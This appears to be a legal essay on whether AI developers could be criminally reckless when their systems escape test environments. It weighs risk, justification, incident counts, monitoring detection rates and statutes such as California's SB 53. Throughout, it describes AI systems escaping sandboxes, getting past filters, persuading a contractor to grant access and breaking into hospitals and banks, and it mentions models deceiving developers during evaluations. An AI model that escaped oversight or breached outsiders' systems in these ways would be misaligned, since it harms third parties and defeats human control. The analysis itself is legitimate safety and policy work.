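Suppose a patient will certainly die without an operation that kills half the people who have it. The expected harm is 0.5 deaths, three times as much as with the revolver. But the risk is justified if the surgeon has no safer method, because the operation gives the patient an even chance of surviving instead of none. The Colorado justices reached the same conclusion about an operation with a 75 percent chance of killing the patient.

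In the third case, a company exposes each of a million people to a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The expected harm is ten deaths. That risk would be easy to justify for a vaccine that saved thousands of lives, but impossible for a publicity stunt. It would also be unjustifiable if the company could remove it with a cheap safeguard.

But an average of ten deaths can come from two very different kinds of risk. If each person's risk is independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about one in 22,000, so the company can be practically certain that it will kill someone. If the risk is instead a single disaster that would kill all million people, the chance that nobody dies is 99,999 in 100,000. Jurors might be horrified in the first case and wonder in the second whether the company had taken a "substantial" risk at all.

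Simons argues that the spread of a risk matters morally as well as its total. In an example from the law professor Leo Katz, a driver is rushing sick passengers to hospital. It is worse for the driver to knowingly kill one pedestrian to save five passengers than to run a 20 percent risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, even though the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both cases.

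### Whether "substantial" is a separate test

Scholars disagree about whether a risk must reach some minimum size before anyone considers the reasons for taking it. *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (Simons 2003) describes two readings of the Code. Under one, "substantial" is a fixed threshold of, say, 5 percent. A defendant would have to know of at least a 5 percent chance of injuring someone with a punch, killing someone with a shot, or selling beer to an underage customer. Under the other, the threshold varies with the harm and the defendant's reasons. A 1 percent risk of death might be substantial, while a risk of mere injury might have to reach 10 percent. An even smaller risk might be enough if the defendant had no decent reason for taking it.

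The drafters' commentary describes awareness of a substantial risk as a requirement, but a footnote suggests that smaller risks might be enough if there is "no pretense of any justification".

In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan favour a single test, in which blame depends on the risks people believe they are imposing and their reasons for imposing them. Their chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2009) argues that whether a risk is substantial can't be separated from whether it is justifiable. Alexander thinks it could be reckless to use a machine that plays Russian roulette on an unwilling victim, however small the chance of its firing, because nothing justifies using it.

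A single test might make too much conduct criminal. Simons gives the example of a man who strolls through a crowd purely because he hopes that someone will bump into him and get hurt. Although the risk is tiny, he is guilty under Alexander and Ferzan's theory because his reason is terrible. Simons nevertheless sympathises with dropping the word "substantial", or at least with adding an exception for people who take small risks for especially bad reasons.

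*Hall* is a compromise between the two readings. The Colorado Supreme Court accepted a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but treated justification as a separate question. That seems the most workable approach, because it covers the revolver case without making the man in the crowd a criminal.

The dispute could decide a case in which the defendant knew of some risk but thought it was tiny. Simons shows that courts have disagreed about such defendants. A New York defendant who claimed to have special powers stabbed a man in the chest with three knives and a hatchet, believing that it would do no harm. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him only of negligent homicide. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter in the case of a woman who died after challenging the defendant to a contest of her knife against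 a loaded gun. The court seemed to find it irrelevant whether the defendant had thought the risk was minimal.

Suppose an AI developer's managers honestly put the chance of a break-in at one in a million when it was really one in ten. If the law separately requires that defendants knew the risk was "substantial", the managers have a good defence. If the law drops that word, their defence is weaker, although their low estimate would still make the decision to go ahead look more reasonable.

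### What could justify a dangerous experiment

A defendant does not have to know that a risk is unjustifiable. Simons, citing Treiman's *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981), concludes that the defendant must be aware that the risk is substantial, but that the jury mostly decides whether it is justified. So an executive's sincere belief that progress in AI is worth a few break-ins is no defence if the jury disagrees. Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, would also require the defendant to be aware that the risk is unjustifiable.

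Jurors could still take the value of the research into account. A test that shows how an AI system attacks computers may help people defend them, and a jury should give that more weight than a demonstration meant to impress investors. But only the benefit of taking this particular risk counts. Hall could not defend his speed by listing the health benefits of skiing, because he could have had those at a safer speed. Similarly, a developer could not justify an unsafe test by saying that AI may one day cure cancer.

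The developer has to compare the risky test with the safest way of learning the same thing. Suppose a hacking test could run on a sealed copy of the internet with equally good results, for an extra $200,000 and a two-week delay. Then the only benefit of using a live connection is saving $200,000 and two weeks. If the sealed copy would miss behaviour that appears only on the real internet, the live test has a further benefit, and the jury would have to decide whether that benefit was worth the danger to outsiders.

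Whether those outsiders agreed to the risk also matters. A patient chooses a dangerous operation and stands to gain from it, but the owner of a computer that an escaped AI system breaks into normally neither chooses the risk nor stands to gain from it. Simons argues that people often consent to very small risks, or would if they understood them, and that this is part of why careful driving is acceptable even for a trivial errand. Some owners might welcome a test of their defences, but the developer can ask them first. Staff who volunteer to take part can accept risks to their own machines but not to a hospital's.

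A defendant whose reason for taking a risk falls just short of justifying it may get very little credit for that reason. Katz (2003), in *Harm and Justification in Negligence*, calls this the "partial credit" problem. His example is a driver who speeds through a busy market to take an injured passenger to hospital and kills several pedestrians. The driver is innocent if the injury was serious enough to justify the speed, but if it was not quite serious enough, he is guilty of manslaughter and hardly better off than someone who sped for no reason. Katz finds this strange, since a driver who was nearly justified seems only slightly to blame. The Code's requirement of a gross deviation should protect some of these drivers, because a person who misjudges a close question has not fallen far below the standard.

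### "A competitor would do it anyway"

An AI developer might argue that if it held back, a rival would run the same test, so holding back would protect nobody.

This is a weak argument, because recklessness concerns the risk that the defendant's own conduct creates. If another skier had been coming down just as wildly behind Hall, Cobb would have been in danger either way, but Hall's skiing would have been no safer and no better justified. If the argument worked, every competitor in a dangerous race could use the others' recklessness to excuse their own.

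A developer could make a better argument if its rival was more careless. It might say that it needed to find a weakness first so that people could repair the weakness before the rival's system exploited it. That is a real social benefit, and the developer might only need to raise a reasonable doubt, because the prosecution has to prove that the risk was unjustifiable. Jurors would probably want documents from before the test showing that this was the plan, and evidence that the developer shared what it learned.

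If engineers could have repaired a broken filter in two days, a developer competing with a rival would have to justify not waiting those two days. Waiting might have let the rival get ahead, but it would be hard to convince a jury that preventing this justified a serious risk of a hospital's computers being hacked.

### Gross deviation and industry custom

Even an unjustifiable risk is reckless only if taking it was a gross deviation from a law-abiding person's conduct. In judging Hall's skiing, the Colorado Supreme Court began with a state law that makes skiers responsible for avoiding anyone below them. Breaking that law was not enough for a crime, but an extreme violation could be evidence of a gross deviation. The court also considered that Hall had been out of control for a considerable distance, because any skier can lose control for a moment. A developer whose safeguard failed for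 ten seconds is like a skier who briefly loses control, while one that left it broken for a month is more like Hall.

The court compared Hall with a reasonable, trained ski racer who worked at a resort. By the same reasoning, jurors should compare an AI developer with a law-abiding company that has equally expert staff.

What other companies do is useful evidence here. Robinson notes that people can get some guidance from whether others have commonly tolerated a risk. If every other developer disconnects its test machines from the internet and one does not, that developer will struggle to explain why. A developer that took the same precautions as everyone else has a much better case, because jurors may hesitate to call normal practice a gross deviation and may find it easier to believe that the staff thought the test was safe.

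Custom is not a complete defence, though, because a whole industry can be careless. The best-known American decision on this is a civil one, also by Learned Hand. In 1932 he held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose, but Hand thought that an entire trade might be too slow to adopt an available safeguard, and that courts had to decide what care was required.

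The Code's wording leads to the same result, since it compares the defendant with a law-abiding person, not the average competitor. If every AI developer ran hacking tests behind unreliable filters, they could all be grossly deviating from a law-abiding person's standard of conduct. Convicting one of them would be harder in practice, because its lawyers could call engineers from the other companies to testify that they had done the same.

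That testimony would be less persuasive in an industry of a few young companies that share commercial reasons to hurry than in one that had refined its methods over decades. It would also be less persuasive after the common practice had visibly failed. If a developer read how a rival's AI system got past a filter and then relied on the same kind of filter, it could hardly claim to have thought the industry custom was safe, even though it had followed that custom.

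## What repeated incidents prove, and why no count settles recklessness

A prior incident can help a prosecutor show that a defendant who heard about it had notice of the risk. A series of incidents also helps to measure the risk. If a system escaped in five of its last fifty tests and nothing has changed, it has roughly a one in ten chance of escaping in the next. A developer's response to each incident is also evidence of how seriously it took the danger.

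American judges have examined repeated incidents most closely in civil suits against cities. A federal statute called section 1983 lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights, but a city doesn't have to pay just because one of its employees broke the law. The victim must trace the violation to the city's own policy. One way is to show that the city's leaders were "deliberately indifferent", for example by not training staff after repeated violations.

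Unlike criminal recklessness, that test is partly objective, so it can be enough that the leaders should have known about the problem. The outcomes of these cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a jury would convict an AI developer. But the judges had to work out what a series of incidents proves, and much of their reasoning applies to any series. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court majority accepted that leaders who stick to an approach that has failed may be consciously disregarding the consequences.

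There are six reasons why a rule based on this kind of evidence, such as "any developer with more than ten incidents is reckless," would not work.

### A count leaves out the number of attempts

In 2005, Kevin Peterson and his wife fell asleep in their truck in Fort Worth, Texas, after drinking at a dance club. By his account, two police officers dragged him out and handcuffed him, and one then kneed him in the thigh. He had a ruptured artery and spent almost two weeks in the hospital. Peterson sued the city and pointed to 27 complaints of excessive force against its police in four years.

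In *Peterson v. City of Fort Worth*, Jolly (2009) wrote for a federal appeals court that the 27 complaints did not prove a pattern, because Peterson had not shown how many arrests the police had made. The department had more than 1,500 officers and dealt with over 67,000 crimes in a single year. The complaints would amount to one for about every 3,700 arrests if the police had made 100,000 arrests in the four years, but one for every ten if they had made only 270.

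The escape rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Suppose an AI developer has had five escapes in five million runs, where a run is one session in which an AI system works on a task. Almost all of the runs were translations on machines with no internet connection, but 100 were hacking tests, and all five escapes happened in those tests. The rate is one in a million for all runs and one in 20 for hacking tests. A jury considering a hacking test should use the second figure, just as the Colorado justices looked at how Nathan Hall himself skied.

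### Incidents differ in severity and cause

A count of incidents doesn't measure how serious each one is. If an AI system saves files in the wrong folder on its developer's own computers forty times and shuts down a hospital's patient records once, the shutdown is only one of forty-one incidents.

Differences in cause are harder to deal with. John Thompson, the plaintiff in *Connick*, spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row. New Orleans prosecutors had convicted him of attempted armed robbery without giving his lawyers a lab report showing that the robber's blood was type B. Thompson's was type O. Because of that conviction, he chose not to testify at his murder trial, and the jury convicted him. His investigator found the report a month before the scheduled execution. Jurors at a retrial found him not guilty of the murder, and another jury later awarded him $14 million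 from the district attorney's office for failing to train its prosecutors.

The Supreme Court threw out the award by five votes to four. In the ten years before the robbery trial, Louisiana courts had overturned four other convictions because prosecutors from the same office had withheld evidence. The majority decided that these cases had not alerted the office to the problem, because none involved blood, a laboratory report or any other scientific evidence.

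Bandes (2011), in *The Lone Miscreant, the Self-Training Prosecutor, and Other Fictions*, criticised the majority for its "relentlessly atomistic lens". She has a point, because almost any two incidents look different when described in enough detail. In all five cases prosecutors had withheld evidence they owed the defence, and a worried manager could easily have seen a single problem.

Suppose four AI systems escape from their tests in one year. One guesses a password, one finds a gap in a filter, one talks a contractor into giving it access, and one exploits an unknown software bug. An engineer could treat these as unrelated accidents and repair each fault, or she could conclude that the systems keep trying routes until one works. If she concludes that, she knows the next test is dangerous, even if the fifth system escapes by a new route. In *Farmer*, the case about assaults in prison,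 the Supreme Court likewise thought it irrelevant whether a risk came from one source or several.

To help prove recklessness, earlier incidents must have been similar enough to make the defendant realise what might happen next, though their technical details do not have to match.

### Only incidents that people knew about can show awareness

Suppose a developer runs a hacking test in February, and the AI system breaks into a bank. In May, staff go through old logs and find twelve earlier escapes that nobody had noticed. The developer has now had thirteen incidents, but its staff knew of none when they ran the February test. The twelve escapes might help prove how large the risk was, but not that anyone was aware of it, unless somebody had deliberately avoided reading the logs. If the developer repeats the test in June without changing anything, its staff will know of all thirteen.

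The *Connick* majority applied the same logic to the district attorney's office. Violations that happened at the same time as the one in Thompson's case, or later, could not have warned the office beforehand.

Incidents can also come too quickly for anyone to learn from them. If an AI system breaks into thirty companies in one night while everyone is asleep, the developer made only one decision, to start the run. Whether that counts as one incident or thirty is open to argument. It would be different if an engineer noticed the second break-in at midnight and left the system running until morning.

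A count of a developer's own incidents would also miss what its staff learned from incidents elsewhere. An engineer who has read a detailed report on a rival's break-in may know more about the danger than one who has experienced a minor escape at work.

### Repaired faults count the same as ignored ones

Two developers can have the same number of escapes and respond to them very differently. Suppose each has five in a year. After every escape, one developer stops testing, finds the fault, repairs it and checks the repair. The other runs the system with the same broken filter all year and restarts it each morning.

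How a company responds to an incident matters for several parts of the definition of recklessness. A good repair makes the next run less risky, gives the staff a reason to believe that run is safe, and is what a law-abiding company would do. A criminal jury has no separate rule like the one in *Farmer* for officials who respond reasonably, but it could consider the response under the ordinary definition.

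Some responses to incidents do little to help a defendant. The Fort Worth police investigated all 27 complaints, which Jolly thought was some evidence that the city did not condone excessive force. But they upheld only four, and he conceded that this might help Peterson. Similarly, if an AI developer wrote a careful report after every escape and then changed nothing, the reports would mainly prove that it knew about the escapes.

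Even a developer that makes real repairs may eventually have trouble defending them. If it has repaired a different fault after each of five escapes, its engineers have good reason to suspect that repairing one fault at a time doesn't work. A sixth test that relies on the same method is more dangerous than it would appear from the repair log, and the engineers may well know it.

### Developers that search harder find more

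Imagine two AI labs. Lab X has done 10 million runs and found 80 incidents. Its monitoring is good and detects 80 percent of the incidents that happen. Lab Y has done only 1,000 runs and found 3 incidents, but its monitoring detects just 5 percent. (A lab can estimate its detection rate by staging escapes and checking how many of them the monitoring catches.)

Dividing the number of incidents found by the share detected gives an estimate of how many happened. The estimate is 100 for Lab X (80 ÷ 0.80) and 60 for Lab Y (3 ÷ 0.05).

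| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents found | 80 | 3 |
| Observed rate | 1 in 125,000 runs | 1 in 333 runs |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 5% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated true rate | 1 in 100,000 runs | About 1 in 17 runs |

Lab X looks about 27 times worse than Lab Y by the count of incidents found. But a run at Lab Y is 375 times as dangerous as a run at Lab X by observed rates, and 6,000 times as dangerous by estimated true rates.

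Three incidents are a small sample, so the estimate for Lab Y is rough. With the usual 95 percent margin of error, the true rate could be from about 12 to 175 incidents per 1,000 runs. Even at 12, each run at Lab Y would be about 1,200 times as dangerous as one at Lab X.

Under a rule that more than ten known incidents make a developer reckless, Lab X would be reckless and Lab Y would not. The rule would also give both labs a reason to monitor less. If Lab X had detected only 5 percent of its incidents, it would have found about five and stayed under the limit. Lab Y would have found about 48 and far exceeded the limit if it had monitored as well as Lab X.

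Judge Montalvo had a similar worry. He disagreed with Jolly about Fort Worth and wanted a jury to decide whether the city was liable. One of the two officers testified that she saw her colleague knee Peterson, but she never filed the report that the department required when officers used force, and the department did not discipline her. The police academy's manual told officers that "if it's not in your report, it didn't happen". Supervisors and training staff were supposed to read these reports to decide whether officers needed more training, so if officers didn't file them, nobody would find out who needed it.

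A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to monitor their systems and by judging them on estimated true incident rates. That would be much better than a count, but developers would probably measure their own detection rates and would have a reason to exaggerate them.

It still wouldn't settle recklessness, because the staff of Lab Y might not know how poor their monitoring is. They might think the true rate is the 1 in 333 they observed. That belief hardly helps them in this case, because even at that rate, another 1,000 runs would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one more incident.

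### One warning can be enough, and so can none

The justices in *Connick* accepted that a city could occasionally be liable without any earlier violations. Their example, from an older case, was a city that arms its police and sends them after fleeing suspects without teaching them when the law allows them to shoot. Illegal shootings would be highly predictable, so the first victim would not need to prove a pattern. The majority thought prosecutors were different because lawyers have already studied the law.

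Nicholas Glisson managed serious health problems successfully until he went to prison in Indiana, where his health collapsed and he died. The state had issued guidelines on managing chronic diseases in prison seven years earlier, but Corizon, the company that provided the medical care, had no system for coordinating the treatment of chronically ill prisoners. Glisson's mother sued and lost, but the Seventh Circuit revived her case in *Glisson v. Indiana Department of Corrections* (2017). Courthouse News reported the majority's view that a jury could find that Corizon knew what would sometimes happen without coordinated treatment. The majority said that "no magic number of injuries" had to occur first. Four of the ten judges dissented, and the ruling only allowed a jury to hear the case.

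A person can also be criminally reckless before any incident has occurred. Suppose a team gives an AI system a live internet connection and tells it to obtain, by any means, a file that only one hospital has. An engineer warns the manager that the system will break into the hospital's computers. The manager replies that this would make a great demonstration and starts the test. If the system breaks in, a jury could find the manager reckless even though the developer had never had an incident before.

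### How small risks add up

A risk that is tiny in one run can become large over many. Suppose each run has a one in 100,000 chance of an incident, as at Lab X, and the runs are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not affect the chances in another. The chance that a single run passes without an incident is 0.99999. The chance that n runs all do is 0.99999 multiplied by itself n times, so

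chance of at least one incident = 1 − 0.99999ⁿ

For 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.37, or about 63 percent. The chance is below 100 percent even though the average is one incident per batch, because some batches will have two or three incidents and others will have none.

| Runs | Average number of incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
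| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Runs at one company are rarely independent, since they often rely on the same safeguards. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a lab's filter has a hidden fault, and that a faulty filter lets one run in 100 escape. Any given run still has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping. But the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs is only about 0.1 percent, because the filter is probably sound. If it is faulty, the lab should expect about 1,000 incidents.

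What one incident proves depends on whether the runs are independent. If they are, and the lab already knew the odds, it learns nothing new from an escape, and the next run still has a one in 100,000 chance of an incident. If the runs instead share a filter, and systems can escape only when that filter is faulty, a single escape proves that it is faulty. The risk of the next run is then one in 100, a thousand times the lab's earlier estimate. An engineer who understands this and carries on is knowingly taking that higher risk.

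### Judging the single run or the whole programme

Over a million runs, a developer with these odds can be practically certain that at least one incident will happen, but nobody can predict which run will cause it or who the victim will be. Simons analysed this kind of awareness in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that some workers will die, although each day's work is fairly safe. If practical certainty over the whole business counted as knowledge, the company would have killed those workers knowingly. Courts don't normally treat such companies that way, and Simons largely defends their approach.

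The same problem arises for recklessness, because a risk too small to be substantial in one run may be substantial over a year. A court could assess the risk of the single run or of the whole programme.

The argument for judging each run separately is that otherwise a developer could become criminal just by being large. A hundred small labs that each do 10,000 runs expose the public to the same total risk as one big lab that does a million. Each small lab has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one incident, while the big lab has a 99.995 percent chance even though it is no less careful. If there is a good enough reason for each run, it seems odd that there would not be a good enough reason for a million of them together.

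The argument for judging the whole programme is that executives approve a plan for a million runs rather than deciding on each run separately. If they understand the odds, they know roughly how many incidents to expect. Heinzerling (2006), in *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*, argues that using cost-benefit analysis to make environmental policy is incompatible with a deeply rooted moral rule against knowingly killing people. Moffa, in *Environmens Rea*, builds on her essay to consider whether environmental policy decisions could be crimes, and thinks it makes no moral difference that nobody knows who will die.

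Their argument is a serious answer to an executive who says he never put any particular person in much danger. Taken strictly, though, it would condemn much that most people accept, such as a government building a motorway knowing that people will die on it.

The inequality from the law of unjustifiable risks helps here. For a programme of n runs, the risk is unjustifiable when:

n × probability × severity > the smaller of (n × the benefit of one run) and (the cost of making the programme safe)

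If the only way to avoid the risk is to give up the runs, the expected harm and the benefit lost by stopping both grow in proportion to the number of runs, n, so n cancels out. A million runs are then exactly as justified as one, as people who would judge each run separately argue. But many precautions cost the same however many runs there are.

Suppose each run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, and an incident does $2 million of damage on average. The expected damage is then $20 per run. Each run is worth $100 to society, and a $500,000 filter would remove the risk. Nobody would buy the filter to prevent $20 of expected damage from one run, but over a million runs the expected damage is $20 million, far more than the filter costs. A court that looked only at single runs would find each of them justified and would never blame the lab for not buying the filter.

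For a small lab that does 10,000 runs, the expected damage is $200,000, so the filter would cost more than the damage it prevented. The big lab has less excuse for not using the filter, because it can spread the cost over more runs.

The best approach is to judge the decision the defendant actually made, such as an engineer's decision to start one run or an executive's decision to approve a whole programme. The *Model Penal Code* allows this because it defines "conduct" to include a series of acts where relevant. The executive would still not be reckless merely because the programme was large. Prosecutors would have to show that the programme was unjustifiable, most likely by pointing to a precaution the executive knew about and did not take.

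### Whether some number must be enough

Many people will still feel that there has to be a limit, and that an AI developer that carries on after a hundred break-ins must be reckless, whatever the definition says.

Repetition makes it much harder to deny awareness. After one break-in, an executive might plausibly say that she never saw the report. But if she had an even chance of seeing each report, the chance that she missed ten in a row would be about one in 1,000, and for twenty it would be about one in a million. These figures assume that each miss was independent, which would be false if, for example, her assistant had deleted all the reports. Repetition also makes it harder for her to say that she saw the reports but thought each break-in was a fluke.

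Repetition can also weaken a developer's justification. Engineers may learn something valuable about what the system can do from the first test that ends in a break-in. They probably learn very little from the twentieth test that ends the same way, so most of the benefit that was supposed to justify the danger is gone.

But a person can be fully aware of a risk and still be right to take it. A surgeon who takes only desperate cases may lose a hundred patients over a career without being reckless. Lab X, with its 80 known incidents, might also have a good defence if it repaired each fault, took every reasonable precaution and did valuable work. However, its victims never agreed to the risk, as the surgeon's patients did.

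People who imagine a hundred break-ins usually also imagine that the same fault caused each one, that the bosses knew about it, and that the company couldn't be bothered to make an easy repair. A developer like that is almost certainly reckless, but it was probably already reckless by the second break-in.

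## Where the law does use numbers

There are good reasons to want a count that defines recklessness, even if no count can. A driver named Rudy Stanko once persuaded the Montana Supreme Court of those reasons.

### Eighty-five miles an hour

In the mid-1990s Montana required daytime drivers only to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. At about 8 a.m. on a Sunday in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 mph and ticketed him. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow, with hills and curves. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast but never said what speed would have been acceptable.

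The state's attorney general also could not say how fast a person could drive a sound new car on a clear, dry interstate and be certain of obeying the law. When he was asked this at the Montana Supreme Court, he replied that it depended, because about 190 patrol officers were on the road and each used their own judgment.

In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the state's speed rule as too vague. Drivers could not know in advance when they were breaking the law, and police officers, judges and juries were in effect setting the speed limit case by case.

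An AI developer could make the same complaint about recklessness. If its engineers ask a lawyer how many escapes they can have before they must stop testing, the lawyer can only say that it depends. A number would give them a straight answer. It would also treat two developers with the same record alike, and make it harder for prosecutors to charge a company whose politics they dislike while ignoring its rival. (It wouldn't make that impossible, since police officers still choose which speeding drivers to stop.)

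But officers had stopped Stanko twice more in 1996, at 117 mph and 121 mph, each time as he came over the crest of a hill on a narrow road. They charged him with reckless driving, which Montana also defines without a number, as driving in "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. A day after its first ruling, the court upheld both convictions in a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998).

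The majority suggested that some speeds might be extreme enough to be reckless on their own. Justice Terry Trieweiler, who had written the opinion in Stanko's favour the day before, disagreed. He asked whether a reckless speed would be the same in a 1998 Porsche as in a 1981 Dodge, or in bad weather as in good. He had wanted the speeding law to set a number, but he thought that speed without its circumstances proved nothing about disregard for safety.

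Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported that Montana's numerical speed limit took effect in May 1999. Reckless driving remained a separate offence. Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, published while officials were still choosing the limit, explained that a conviction for reckless driving required evidence of disregard for people or property.

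### What other counts do

Drunk-driving laws work in much the same way. In almost every state, a driver with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more commits an offence, however well they are driving. If that driver kills someone, the number alone does not make the killing reckless manslaughter. Prosecutors still have to prove that the driving itself was reckless. (Under the *Model Penal Code*, drivers can't defend themselves by saying that they were too drunk to notice the risk.)

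Federal workplace safety law counts violations to set fines. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is about ten times the maximum for a first serious one. One substantially similar earlier violation is enough to make a new one a repeat, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not have to prove anything about the employer's attitude. "Willful" violations, which depend on the employer's state of mind, are a separate category. Unsafe conditions are a crime under that law only if a willful violation of a safety standard kills a worker.

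Mining has the system closest to what people may imagine for AI. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reviews every mine's record at least once a year for a "pattern of violations". It counts citations and orders for violations that are reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021), a mine qualifies for further scrutiny if it receives at least 100 of these in 12 months and at least 40 orders or citations of more severe kinds. A mine that receives at least 50 also qualifies if it does badly on three other measures, including the severity of its injuries compared with similar mines.

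Another of the three measures adjusts for inspection time by counting citations per 100 inspection hours. Suppose two mines each receive 60 citations, but inspectors spent 500 hours at the first and 1,500 at the second. The first has 12 citations per 100 hours and the second has four. MSHA's threshold is eight, so only the first mine reaches it.

The second mine could still fail this measure if inspectors rated the operator's negligence as "high" or "reckless disregard" in at least a quarter of its citations. So "reckless disregard" is one of the things MSHA counts. Inspectors judge it for each violation, and no total number of violations establishes it. (MSHA also gives the phrase its own meaning, the absence of the slightest degree of care.)

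A mine that meets the criteria does not automatically receive a notice, because eCFR's *Pattern criteria*, the current federal rule, also requires MSHA to consider mitigating circumstances. If MSHA does issue a notice and finds another serious violation within 90 days, miners must leave the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. The rule's introduction, which CustomsMobile reproduces, refers to repeated violations that demonstrate an operator's "disregard" for miners' health and safety. But it gives the procedure's purpose as restoring safe conditions, and reaching 100 citations does not carry a prison sentence.

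MSHA can use fairly crude numbers because a mistake leads to a review or the temporary closure of part of a mine. It can also change the numbers. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears mine safety disputes, Congress passed the underlying law in 1977, but MSHA introduced numerical criteria only in 2007, after disasters at three mines the year before. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations Screening Criteria and Scoring Model* (2009) covered 24 months of records instead of 12 and set a minimum of only ten citations for some surface mines.

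Operators get plenty of warning, because they can check their own records with an online tool that MSHA updates monthly (Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, 2024). MSHA may also postpone a notice if the operator has an approved programme of improvements. However, the numbers help only if somebody acts on them in time. The Upper Big Branch mine met the criteria in 2010, but ISHN's *MSHA puts 13 mines on notice for potential pattern of violations* reported this only after an explosion there had killed 29 miners.

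### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses numerical thresholds in its rules for AI developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

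Developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A large developer that fails to report one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

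A developer's duty to report does not depend on whether it was reckless. The figure of 50 people is not a threshold for blame. It was 100 in an early California Assembly analysis of the bill and 50 in a later one.

The thresholds are also too high to cover the incident that started the argument about AI and recklessness. OpenAI did not have to report its system's break-in at Hugging Face under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The break-in fell outside the law mainly because it did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour.

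### What a legislature may tell jurors

A statute that went further and presumed any developer with ten incidents in a year to be reckless would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

David Sandstrom confessed to killing a woman in Montana in 1976, but his lawyer argued that a personality disorder and alcohol had kept him from doing it purposely or knowingly. The prosecution wanted the judge to tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The defence lawyer offered precedents against this, and the judge replied that the lawyer could give them to the Supreme Court.

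The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the defendant in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). Jurors could have understood the judge's instruction to mean that they had to find intent once they knew he had acted voluntarily, or that he had to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Court applied the same reasoning to a presumption that jurors knew the defendant could rebut. An escaped prisoner had shot a man through a front door and said that the gun went off by accident when the man slammed the door, and the Court held that he did not have to prove this.

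The closest precedent for a rule about ten incidents is *Carella v. California* (1989), in which the Supreme Court rejected two presumptions based on a number of days. Carella had failed to return a rental car. The trial judge told jurors that the law presumed embezzlement once a car was five days late, and presumed intent to steal if the customer still had it 20 days after the owner demanded it back. A car that is five days late may suggest theft, but jurors must be free to decide that the customer was in hospital. They must also be free to decide that a developer with ten incidents didn't understand the risk.

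A legislature has more freedom to create a presumption if jurors may reject it. In *Ulster County Court v. Allen*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the same month as *Sandstrom*, police had stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl and found two handguns in her handbag. New York law allowed jurors to presume that everyone in the car possessed the guns, but the judge had made clear that they could reject the presumption. The Court upheld it because the facts of the case made it more likely than not that all four possessed the guns. When prosecutors have no other evidence, such an inference must be strong enough to prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt.

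A third option is to make the count an element of a new crime. Drunk-driving law developed this way. Early statutes treated a certain alcohol level as evidence that a driver was drunk, and states later made driving at that level an offence in itself.

| What a statute might say | What jurors would do | Would it survive in court? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with ten incidents must be treated as reckless | Count the incidents and stop | Almost certainly not |
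| Jurors may infer that an executive who received ten incident reports knew of the risk | Weigh the inference with the other evidence | Probably, if it fits the facts |
| Running another hacking test after ten incidents without an outside review is a crime | Decide whether the incidents and the test happened | Probably, if the statute says clearly what an incident is |

The inference in the second row covers only awareness. Prosecutors would still have to prove the other parts of recklessness.

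The crime in the third row has no such requirements, so a developer could be guilty of it without having been reckless. That is a reason to keep the penalty modest. The legislature could call the new crime "recklessness", but the name would be misleading.

### Crimes of degree

Recklessness might seem too vague to enforce, as Montana's speed rule was. For more than a century, defendants have argued that criminal laws are too vague. In 1913, officers of a turpentine company in Savannah, Georgia, made this objection to charges under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. They argued that because the Act covered only "undue" restrictions on competition, they could go to prison if their honest estimate of what was undue differed from a jury's.

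In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the law was full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A killing could be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous the act was in the circumstances the killer knew about, and someone who misjudged the danger could face the death penalty.

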